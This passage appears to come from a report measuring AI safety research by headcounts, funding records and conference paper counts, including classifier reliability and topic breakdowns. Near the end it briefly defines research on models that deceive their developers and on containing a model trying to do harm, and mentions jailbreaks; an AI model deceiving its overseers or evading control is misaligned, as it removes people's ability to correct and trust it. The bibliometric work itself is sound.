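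This method is bad at detecting the kind of growth that Leech predicted. A professor who turns her existing laboratory towards safety is easy to miss because she doesn't found a new organisation. An academic who works on technical safety told McAleese that his count measured people at AI safety organisations. The academic added that it missed researchers who focus on safety without using the label, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes and "responsible AI" centres. McAleese agreed with the first point. The number of safety papers at major conferences has also risen much faster than his headcount, which suggests that it leaves out many authors.

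The classification of the Stanford Center for AI Safety can vary. In 2020 Leech used it as an example of mainstream work, because it covered many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. On McAleese's 2025 list it is the largest university entry, with 20 full-time equivalents. Its research may have changed, or Leech and McAleese may have defined the field differently.

Companies also complicate the forecast. One of Leech's first readers thought it plausible that industry would take up safety while academia never did, and Leech agreed that industry would be the bigger player. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies and non-profit organisations increasingly do the safety work. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication on AI policy.) Leech counted company safety teams as part of the dedicated community, so their growth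 makes it harder for academia to overtake that community. By late 2025 academia had not overtaken the people who work directly on advanced-AI risk. It may have done so if adjacent research is included, but that again depends on SL.

### Incentives in universities

Academic safety research no longer lacks student demand. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in academia, where alignment had until recently seemed a fringe interest. But what students study depends partly on what they can publish. A commenter on the 2023 forecast said that serious AI conferences and journals want papers that either demonstrate that something works or use theory to explain a known phenomenon. He thought work on controlling fully autonomous future systems usually did neither, and he couldn't see how a student would build a dissertation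 from it. He expected new academic money to go to subjects like stopping chatbots from giving out bomb recipes, reducing bias and protecting privacy.

Such incentives can raise S while lowering SL. Suppose the share of academics working on short-term safety in the example doubles from 5% to 10%, while pressure to publish quick results halves SL to 5%. The number of relevant researchers falls from 1,080 to 765, even though twice as many people now say they work on safety.

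Slow publication and limited equipment are also problems for academic researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than any university can afford, and companies restrict access to their best systems. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Transformer also reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research.

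Companies put pressure on researchers too. A former OpenAI employee described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and he said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A professor doesn't need approval from such staff. Peer review by strangers is slow, but it also offers some protection against groupthink in a community where funders and researchers are often friends. Leech mentioned that universities also have more senior people who can train beginners, access to government money, and influence on policy, though his model ignores these advantages.

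*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay arguing for more academic work in the field, says that pressure to publish helps because it forces researchers to solve concrete problems. One critic replied that it makes them choose problems they can solve quickly with present systems. Another thought that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. The essay's author answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs influenced a model's output. Whether those methods count as progress on advanced AI is the same dispute as the one over SL, and the radiology commenter would presumably have said that they don't.

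The same critic advised donors to fund particular projects by particular professors. He suspected that a university given money for a chair in AGI safety would spend it on what its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release.

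## Counting safety papers

Grant records and headcounts both miss some of the academics who study safety, but published papers are public and list their dates and authors. Analysts therefore use papers as a stand-in for effort where nobody has recorded the spending. They can also calculate what share of all AI papers concerns safety.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used keyword searches to make an early count of this kind. They covered 11 areas, from value alignment to privacy, and adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of its results looked relevant. They found that activity had risen strongly since 2015, mostly because of research on interpretability. But the results apparently included a lot of ordinary machine learning. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" were among the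 most common keywords.

Three more recent counts use trained classifiers or language models. One covers the whole English-language literature, and the other two cover papers accepted at leading conferences.

### The whole English-language literature

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has published the broadest count. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number grew 312% over that period. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022.

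ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". That covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and monitoring and control. All three hypothetical projects described earlier, on road signs, lending and deception, would count. But the definition leaves out most research on privacy, which the Federation of American Scientists included, and most work on public policy. Papers that justify their work by better benchmark scores are also less likely to qualify.

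To apply this definition at scale, ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to develop a classifier. Other researchers at the same centre independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and their labels matched the staff's on 75% of them, according to ETO's *Documentation*. In tests, 73% of the articles that the classifier labelled as safety research were safety research, and it found 80% of all the safety articles.

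Those scores are a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy across the whole literature, because the test articles were unusual. Together with a third published score, they imply that about 31% of the test articles concerned safety and that the classifier wrongly labeled about 13% of the rest as safety. At that error rate, it would label at least 13% of all AI research as safety, but it labels only 2%. It must do better on ordinary AI articles, which are easier to reject than the borderline ones ETO's staff tended to collect. But safety articles are so rare that if the classifier wrongly labeled even one ordinary article in 200, about a quarter of the 45,000 would not be about safety.

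### The fall in the American share

ETO reported that 30% of the safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had at least one author at an American organisation. In the newer edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, the share is 21%. ETO now lists 11,829 American articles and 6,772 Chinese ones. The American count and share together imply a worldwide total of about 56,000.

Some of the fall in the American share is probably real, because American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew 365% and India's 1,481% from a much smaller base. But the American count also fell by about 1,700 articles, to 13,500 (30% of 45,000). Moving the period forward by a year replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the count if American output was growing. Changes to the data must explain why it fell.

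ETO made several such changes. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for matching authors to organisations and countries, which lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of ETO's publications. The loss was fairly even across regions, so it would have cut 13,500 to about 12,600 without changing the American share much. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the new affiliation data.

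As a rough estimate, if American researchers published 1,000 more safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, the expected count would be about 13,600, or 24% of the new total. Faster growth elsewhere would then account for about six of the nine percentage points, and the corrected affiliations for the other three.

Even this may overstate the role of foreign growth. If China had been displacing the United States, its share should have risen, but it stayed at 12% in both editions despite China's rapid growth. Among the most cited tenth of articles, China's share fell from 18% to 16% while the American share fell from 44% to 30%. Some articles with no country information still count toward the total, which lowers every country's share. The change from 30% to 21% is therefore poor evidence that American universities have cut back on safety.

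American researchers still devote a larger share of their AI work to safety than Chinese researchers do. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, citing ETO's first edition, reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. Dividing the newer safety counts by ETO's AI totals gives 4.5% for American papers and 1.5% for Chinese ones from 2019 to 2024.

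### Papers accepted at conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers typically accept between a fifth and a third of submissions. A count released in July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main general conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class, which is for work on highly capable systems and misalignment, contains 2,328 papers.

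Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro published the other conference count, *Whose Safety?*, in November 2026. They measured the field's size and topics to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. They drew 69,290 papers from ten venues: four for machine learning, three for language processing and three for ethics.

Silva and Oduro define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one in the policies that commit them to act on certain risks. Only the deception project would count as safety, since the road-sign project would go under reliability and the lending project under ethics. The count is still not conservative in the sense used here, because a paper on how a toy model represents numbers can qualify as interpretability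 without mentioning any danger.

Their classification first uses a DeepSeek model to sort every paper into four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. This stage kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers. A related model then rates whether safety or ethics is a side note, an equal goal or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers that treat it as a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

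| | ETO | Three conferences | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | AI articles with an English title or abstract, including preprints | 55,794 accepted papers | 69,290 accepted papers from ten venues |
| Safety means | Almost any work on making AI behave as intended | Work on highly capable systems and misalignment | Much the same, if safety is at least an equal goal |
| Classifier | Model developed from 2,806 hand-labelled articles | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in two versions |
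| Result | About 2% in 2018–2023 | 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

The two conference counts give very similar results year by year:

| Year | Three conferences | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | Not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 0.7% for 2021 and 2022 together |
| 2022 | 1.0% | See 2021 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
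| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | Not covered |

Both series start to rise sharply between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure is provisional because it does not yet include NeurIPS, usually the largest of the three conferences, which takes place at the end of the year. The three had similar shares of safety papers in past years, so adding NeurIPS may not change the figure much.

Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout the period that Silva and Oduro studied. The number of ethics papers still grew almost fourfold, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

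### Why the broadest definition gives the smallest share

ETO counts far more kinds of research as safety than the conference studies do, yet its 2% looks small beside their 6% to 8%. Most of this puzzle comes from comparing different years. ETO's figure is an average for 2018 to 2023, before most of the growth, while the conference figures usually quoted are for 2025 or 2026. Averaging the conference counts over similar periods reverses the order:

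| Count | To 2023 | To 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2% from 2018 | About 3% from 2019 |
| Three conferences | 0.9% from 2019 | 1.9% from 2019 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 0.9% from 2020 | 1.8% from 2020 |

The 3% comes from dividing the implied 56,000 safety articles by the roughly 1.85 million AI articles in ETO's newer data.

The broad definition now gives a share only about twice as large, though the categories it adds should make a bigger difference. *Whose Safety?* classifies 9.2% of accepted papers as safety or ethics. Without privacy research, which ETO mostly excludes, the share is still about 8%, before adding any of the reliability work that ETO includes.

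The remaining difference probably comes from the denominator. ETO says about 10% of English-language AI research has a medical application. A hospital team that trains a standard model to spot tumours adds an article to ETO's total, but would rarely publish it at ICML. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, of which 100 count as safety under a broad definition, and researchers elsewhere publish 9,000 applied articles, of which 90 count. Safety papers then make up 10% of the conference's papers but only 1.9% of the whole literature.

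The conference share is a better measure of what machine-learning specialists work on, because ETO's share also depends on how quickly other sciences are adopting AI. If biologists publish twice as many AI articles next year, ETO's safety share will fall even if the number of safety articles stays the same.

### Moving the boundary on the same papers

Applying two definitions to the same papers directly tests how much the definition matters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had already classified papers from most of the venues in *Whose Safety?*. It studied how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together, and counted robustness and explainability as safety.

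Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 venues for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on papers whose subject they already knew, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. It also matched many unrelated papers, with false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each match by whether its main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

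Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels with those from their first stage:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The last four columns show how each group is classified under the narrower scheme. The two schemes mostly agree about ethics. But of the 2,226 papers that Roytburg and Miller put under safety or explainability, only about 580 (26%) count as safety under the narrower scheme, so the choice of definition changes the count for these papers almost fourfold.

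Much of the difference comes from papers on robustness and explanation methods for ordinary models, which the narrower scheme classifies as reliability. Some papers it classifies as general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, a system avoids actions that its training data barely cover, which may simply improve its performance.

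Yet the wider definition did not produce a longer list overall. The first stage of the narrower scheme found 3,172 safety papers, but only about 680 of them are among the matched papers. Roytburg and Miller lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, and the title matching missed about a fifth of their papers from the shared venues. These gaps probably explain much of the shortfall, but not all of it. The keyword search probably missed relevant papers too, so a count with a wide definition can still come out low.

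### How far the classifiers agree

A language model's labels could be arbitrary, so Silva and Oduro had a second model, Google's Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of papers. They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa corrects for chance because two raters who both reject nearly every paper will agree on most of them, even if they read none.

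In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers. The first model kept 12.1% of the papers and the second would have kept 12.5%. Choosing at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 78% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered almost perfect.

The second stage, which tests motive, was less reliable. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61), which is moderate agreement. About 77% of papers pass this test, so the models could agree often just by passing nearly everything. The published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, so the models exceeded chance by 13 percentage points out of a possible 28.

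Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.79 for the same test. One of the two researchers also reviewed the 34 disagreements about motive and agreed with the original model in 29. But she worked alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with her.

Doubt about the motive test affects the estimated size of the field more than its growth. Counting every safety paper from the first stage would raise the total by 45%, from 2,182 to 3,172. The first-stage count is higher in every year but shows the same upward trend, so the motive test did not create the rise.

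High agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because both models received the same definitions and could have misread an abstract in the same way. In the first stage, the researcher reviewed 30 disagreements and sided with the second model in 18. In all 18, the original model had kept a paper that she would have dropped. Silva and Oduro expected this because they had told the original model to keep doubtful cases. The researcher didn't review papers on which the two models agreed.

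For the same reason, the close match between the two conference counts is weak confirmation. Both counts used models from the same family and nearly the same four classes, and all 17 safety topics in one appear among the 19 in the other. Their papers also overlap heavily. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS account for 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, and the two counts have the same number of papers from these conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023.

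The comparison with Gemma is a better test because Google developed that model separately. An even better test would have people label a random sample of several hundred papers without seeing any model's answer. Roytburg and Miller ran a similar but smaller check, in which two people reviewed 120 of Gemini's decisions. The two agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.925, and each agreed with Gemini on more than 90% of the decisions. Those papers had already passed the keyword search, though, so the check could not detect papers the search had missed.

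### A share of papers is not a share of money

*Whose Safety?* counted 4.0% of accepted papers in 2024 as safety papers. Multiplying that share by the $342 million that CISE planned to spend on AI that year gives about $14 million. This is not an estimate of CISE's spending on safety, because the papers come from all over the world and many have no connection with NSF.

Companies publish at the same conferences as universities. Microsoft alone has 326 articles in the ETO count for 2019 to 2024, and academic budgets don't pay for its salaries or computers. Many papers have authors from both a company and a university, and the papers don't show how the two divided the cost.

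Costs also differ between papers. Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, of which six (6%) are on safety, and the other 94 cost $100,000 each. If each safety paper costs $50,000, because a student can test an existing model, safety papers account for 3% of the total cost. If each costs $300,000, because the team trains its own models or pays hundreds of people to take part in an experiment, they account for 16%. No published figures show which case is closer to reality.

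The conference counts also cover only accepted papers, though a rejected paper costs a laboratory just as much. The safety share can rise because reviewers have come to like the topic, even if researchers do no more work on it. The counts also lag spending, since much of the money behind a 2025 paper was spent in 2024 or earlier. As with grants, the classification depends on how authors word their abstracts.

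Finally, conference counts leave out a lot of safety work, including journal articles, technical reports and papers that exist only as preprints. ETO includes journals and preprints, but not unreleased research or research that its sources don't index. Juric and colleagues noted that many ideas in the field appeared only in blogs and their comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons.

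A count of formal papers can miss much of the writing on AI alignment. The collection described in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) had 707 preprints and 372 other full-length manuscripts, but also 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. These numbers don't show how effort was divided, since a forum post may take an afternoon and a paper a year. But they suggest that paper counts miss more work from independent researchers and non-profit organisations than from universities, where careers depend on formal publication. If so, academics' share of safety papers is larger than their share of the field's work.

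## Who pays for the papers and who writes them

Papers show how much safety research there is and give clues about who supported it. Authors list their employers on the first page, so readers can see who did the research. They often thank their funders at the end, but these acknowledgements show only some of who paid for the work and rarely mention amounts.

### Reading an acknowledgement

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) has an unusually full acknowledgement. It lists five public funders: the Flemish government, Flanders' research foundation, the European Research Council, NSF and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Apple paid for one author's fellowship, and OpenAI donated credits for running its GPT-4o model. The acknowledgement names none of the private safety donors in the grant tables.

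One of the two NSF award numbers has the prefix "FAI", for the Fairness in Artificial Intelligence programme mentioned earlier, so a fairness grant helped to pay for a paper on alignment. NSF award numbers start with the year of the application, here 2018 and 2020, well before ChatGPT. Someone reading the original grant abstracts could hardly have predicted this paper, which is a weakness of any estimate based on abstracts alone.

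Most acknowledgements are less complete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has nine authors and reports that two of them received stipends from MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. Readers can't tell from this who paid the other seven. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) warns that authors may name outside funders and leave out money from their own institutions. A professor's salary therefore tends to be missing from acknowledgements, as it is from grant records.

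Large studies rely on commercial databases, mainly Scopus and Web of Science, which extract funders' names from papers imperfectly. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) compared Web of Science with hand-collected records for 7,510 British cancer papers. The database had funding data for about 93% of the papers that acknowledged a funder, but it listed funders incorrectly in about 32% of cases. Scopus may be worse. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked 14 papers with funding acknowledgements and found that Scopus was missing funders for six. The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds.

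### Ties to safety organisations

The count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS used the papers themselves instead of these databases. About 2,300 safety papers were obtained in full text, and their first pages and acknowledgements were searched for a chosen list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's employer, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 papers, or 26%, had a confirmed tie to something on the list.

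Among private funders, Open Philanthropy is credited in the most papers, with 120, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Those 120 papers are a fifth of the papers with a tie but only about 5% of all the safety papers. That is a small share for the field's largest private donor, though Open Philanthropy also pays for training, policy work and research that never goes to a conference.

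A tie can come through an author's employer or the lead organisation instead of a donor. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Mila, a Montreal institute whose members include many university professors, is credited as the lead organisation on 46. Some of the tied papers must therefore also have public funding.

Ties have become less common. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had one, compared with 150 of the 954 available from 2026, so the share fell from 56% to 16%. The 2019 figure is unreliable because one tied paper more or fewer would have changed it by 11 percentage points. Pooling the years before 2026 gives a more reliable baseline of about 450 tied papers out of roughly 1,350, or a third. The fall from a third to 16% suggests, as the compilers concluded, that most of the recent growth came from researchers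 outside the established safety organisations.

They estimate that they missed around 10% of ties to organisations, some because the credit was deep in an appendix. Conference submissions are also anonymous, and authors normally add acknowledgements only to the final version. If the 2026 texts included more review copies than earlier years did, part of the measured fall comes from missing acknowledgements.

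The count doesn't show that the remaining 1,700 papers are publicly funded. Its compilers describe the list as one of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and the funders they report are all philanthropic. The totals also suggest that they left out ordinary grant agencies such as NSF. In machine learning generally, at least 36% of papers credit a public or non-profit funder, according to the baseline study described below. The same share of 2,300 safety papers would be about 830, but only 600 have a tie of any kind.

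An untied paper may have been funded by an NSF or European grant, by a foundation outside the list, or by a university that pays the professor and student who wrote it out of its own budget. It may also have been written by employees of a company that is not on the list, or its authors may not have declared any funding. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, the only obvious match is OpenAI, which donated credits. This method could therefore count a paper with five public funders as tied to OpenAI, but would probably count it as untied without the credits.

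### AI papers in general

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) provides a baseline for AI research as a whole. Gnewuch and Ruas used Scopus to classify the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences in 2018–2022. Their version of the database did not include NeurIPS, so ICLR and ICML represent machine learning.

| Funding found in Scopus | All ten conferences | Machine learning |
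|---|---|---|
| Public or non-profit | 51% | 36% |
| Company | 10% | 10% |
| None | 40% | 53% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Overall, about 60% of the papers have a recorded funder, which is typical. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) found funding information for 60.6% of 12.8 million papers in Web of Science. The share is well below that in machine learning.

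The 53% of papers with no recorded funding include research that someone paid for. Company researchers seldom thank their employer for their salary, so this group probably includes many papers written entirely inside companies, along with papers by academics on core funding. Scopus's omissions add more papers to the group. If the database lost the funders of a fifth of the machine-learning papers that named one, the true share naming a funder would be about 58%, not 46%. Gnewuch and Ruas also recorded no funding when they could not establish whether a funder was a company.

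The 36% figure also has problems. One person classified the 4,206 funders that appeared at least ten times, which made up about 5% of the 78,333 names but 74% of all mentions. Software then searched the remaining names for known companies. An obscure company that the software didn't recognise would presumably have been counted as "public or non-profit".

The three categories add up to exactly 49,811, so each paper is counted in only one. A paper funded by both NSF and Google is probably counted under company funding. If every company-funded machine-learning paper also had a public grant, the share with public grants would rise from 36% to 46%.

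For AI safety, the larger difficulty is that the 36% counts public and non-profit funders together. Gnewuch and Ruas, for example, thank both the science ministry of Lower Saxony and the Volkswagen Foundation, a private non-profit. Combining the two kinds of funder may do little harm in most branches of computer science, but in safety research it puts NSF and Open Philanthropy in the same category, so the 36% is not a usable estimate of public support.

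The two studies together allow a rough guess at the public share. If safety researchers receive public or non-profit money as often as other machine-learning researchers, about 830 of the 2,300 safety papers would have such funding. The three private funders credited most often account for at most 138 of these, so about 690 papers, or 30% of the total, would credit only other public or non-profit sources. Some of those sources are private foundations, such as Schmidt Sciences, and safety research may not follow the general pattern. Even this generous figure is far below the 74% from treating every untied paper as publicly funded.

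Some evidence suggests that governments dominate the merged category. The funders that appeared most often were the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the German Research Foundation, all public. But that ranking covers a much wider network of papers linked by citation, not just the ten conferences.

### University and company authors

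Authors' employers are easier to identify than their funders. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy.

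Each institution also received a share of the credit for a paper equal to its fraction of the authors, so that a paper with one Stanford author and nine from elsewhere wouldn't count as a whole Stanford paper.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| The same, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of adjusted generative AI papers | 12% | 17% |
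| Citations to all generative AI papers, adjusted | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Universities wrote more of the safety papers, but other researchers cited the companies' work more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The companies' work may have been more influential, or researchers may often cite a paper because they use the company's model or method.

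A few papers can dominate such citation totals. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omitted one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. That is more than the 8,127 they recorded for all of Anthropic's generative AI research, and including the paper would have raised the companies' total by 11%.

The paper counts depend heavily on which institutions are included. The five companies cover much of the leading corporate research outside China, but the six universities are a small part of academia. If we added six more universities, each with half as many adjusted safety papers as the average of the first six, the academic total would rise from 438 to 657, and universities would lead by 2.6 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1. Adding Amazon, Nvidia and the Chinese companies would lower the ratio, but nobody could say by how much without counting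 their papers.

ETO included articles from any institution, not just a chosen set. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, and Tsinghua University in Beijing came fifth. Among highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon ranked first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten. A university can lead this ranking even though companies lead in the study by Strauss and colleagues, because ETO counts highly cited articles instead of adding up their citations. A famous paper therefore counts the same as any other in the group. ETO's definition of safety also covers many kinds of AI besides generative models.

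Counts also depend on the rules for crediting authors. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single employer, preferring institutions on their list, so a professor at Toronto who also worked at Google would count as a Google author. They also counted research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites alongside papers, but not Meta's, which makes Meta's total too low.

The company total is much smaller under a narrower definition. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted only technical research on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was on the company's website or if its first author worked there, so university co-authors had no effect on the count. Some company research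 never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a safety method that also makes models more useful could help competitors.

None of these counts shows whether any university money went into a university paper. Strauss and his colleagues include researchers at University College London and the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, but the funders they thank are three private philanthropies. Papers by publicly funded academics can also be counted as a company's if the academics have a second job there.

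### Dividing the credit for one paper

Even with complete information, an analyst has to decide how much of a paper to attribute to public money. Suppose a university team tests whether language models deceive their supervisors. An NSF grant pays $60,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, and the university pays $30,000 for a doctoral student. A private foundation gives $20,000, and a company donates computing that would sell for $90,000. The total is $200,000, not counting the professor's time.

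Full credit counts any paper with public support as one publicly supported paper. Equal shares divide the paper evenly among its four sources, while cost-weighted shares divide it in proportion to what each source contributed. The second column of the table counts the university's $30,000 as public too, which might be reasonable for a state university but less so for Stanford.

| Rule | Public share, NSF grant only | Public share, with university money |
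|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 100% | 100% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 50% |
| Cost-weighted, computing at its $90,000 sale price | 30% | 45% |
| Cost-weighted, computing at the $30,000 it cost the company | 43% | 64% |
| Cost-weighted, computing left out | 55% | 82% |

Full credit works for counting the papers that public money helped produce. It can't show each contributor's share of the field, because a hundred papers like this one would give NSF, the university, the foundation and the company a hundred credits each. Cost weighting is the right rule for estimating spending, but it requires amounts that acknowledgements almost never include, and the result can depend more on the value assigned to donated computing than on the grant.

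An analyst can divide a paper equally among its funding sources without knowing how much each gave, but the shares depend on how authors list their support. If the NSF money came from two awards and the analyst divided the paper by award, NSF's share would rise from 25% to 40% even though it gave no more money. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* lists four project numbers from the Flemish research foundation alone. If the authors forgot to mention the student's funding, the other three sources would each get a third.

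Existing studies would treat the invented paper in still other ways. Gnewuch and Ruas would probably classify it as company-funded if Scopus recorded the computing company as a funder. In the three-conference count, the paper would have a tie if either the foundation or the company was on the list. Neither study would show NSF's $60,000.

### Matching papers to awards

Nobody appears to have matched a large set of safety papers to the award numbers of public grant agencies. The closest attempt may be *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which compares total funding with publications for each branch of the field. It puts grants for interpretability at roughly $1 million and finds that research attention is about 37 times what that sum would predict. The gap may simply be due to grants missing from the total. Based on the Federation of American Scientists' percentages, CISE alone was probably spending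 about $7 million a year on interpretability in 2021. Matching individual papers to awards would show whether such grants had paid for the research.

The list of 2,328 papers behind the three-conference count is public, so half of the material is ready. An analyst could extract every award number from the papers' acknowledgements, look up the NSF awards in the agency's public records, and note each one's programme and amount and whether its abstract mentions safety. Awards from other countries' agencies would take longer to look up, since each agency has its own numbering and database.

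The result would be a count of safety papers with at least one public grant, including grants for other subjects. To estimate spending, a researcher would also need to count each award's papers on other topics. If authors credit a $600,000 award in 12 papers of similar cost and three are about safety, she could attribute $150,000 to safety. An analyst who read only the award's abstract would record either the full $600,000 or nothing.

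Researchers sometimes credit every grant their laboratory holds, including ones that contributed little, which would inflate the estimate. Awards that led to no conference papers would lower it.

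## Whether academic work addresses advanced AI or present harms

In both conference counts, the most common subjects of safety papers are ways of examining, attacking and training models. Very few papers are mainly about loss of control or weapons, and few mention people AI has harmed.

### What safety papers study

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro sorted 2,182 safety papers by main subject. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of them. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults, for example by looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that make a chatbot ignore its rules. Alignment training adjusts a model so that its answers fit what people want, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

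Four other subjects are much closer to the catastrophes associated with AI safety. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with threats such as a weapon or a cyberattack. Research on scheming studies models that deceive their developers, control research looks for ways to contain a model that is trying to do harm, and biorisk research deals with biological weapons. Together these four account for 28 papers, or 1.3%, and for 101 of 2,328, or 4.3%, in the three-conference count.

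| Main subject | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
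| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Everything else | 209 (9.6%) | 166 (7.1%) |

The gap between 1.3% and 4.3% comes partly from the years covered. The three-conference count includes 2026, which supplied 999 of its papers, and research on scheming and dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing. But the extra year probably can't explain the whole gap. If the four subjects made up 1.3% of that count's papers before 2026, their share would have to rise more than sixfold in a year, to 8.4%, to bring their total to 101 papers.

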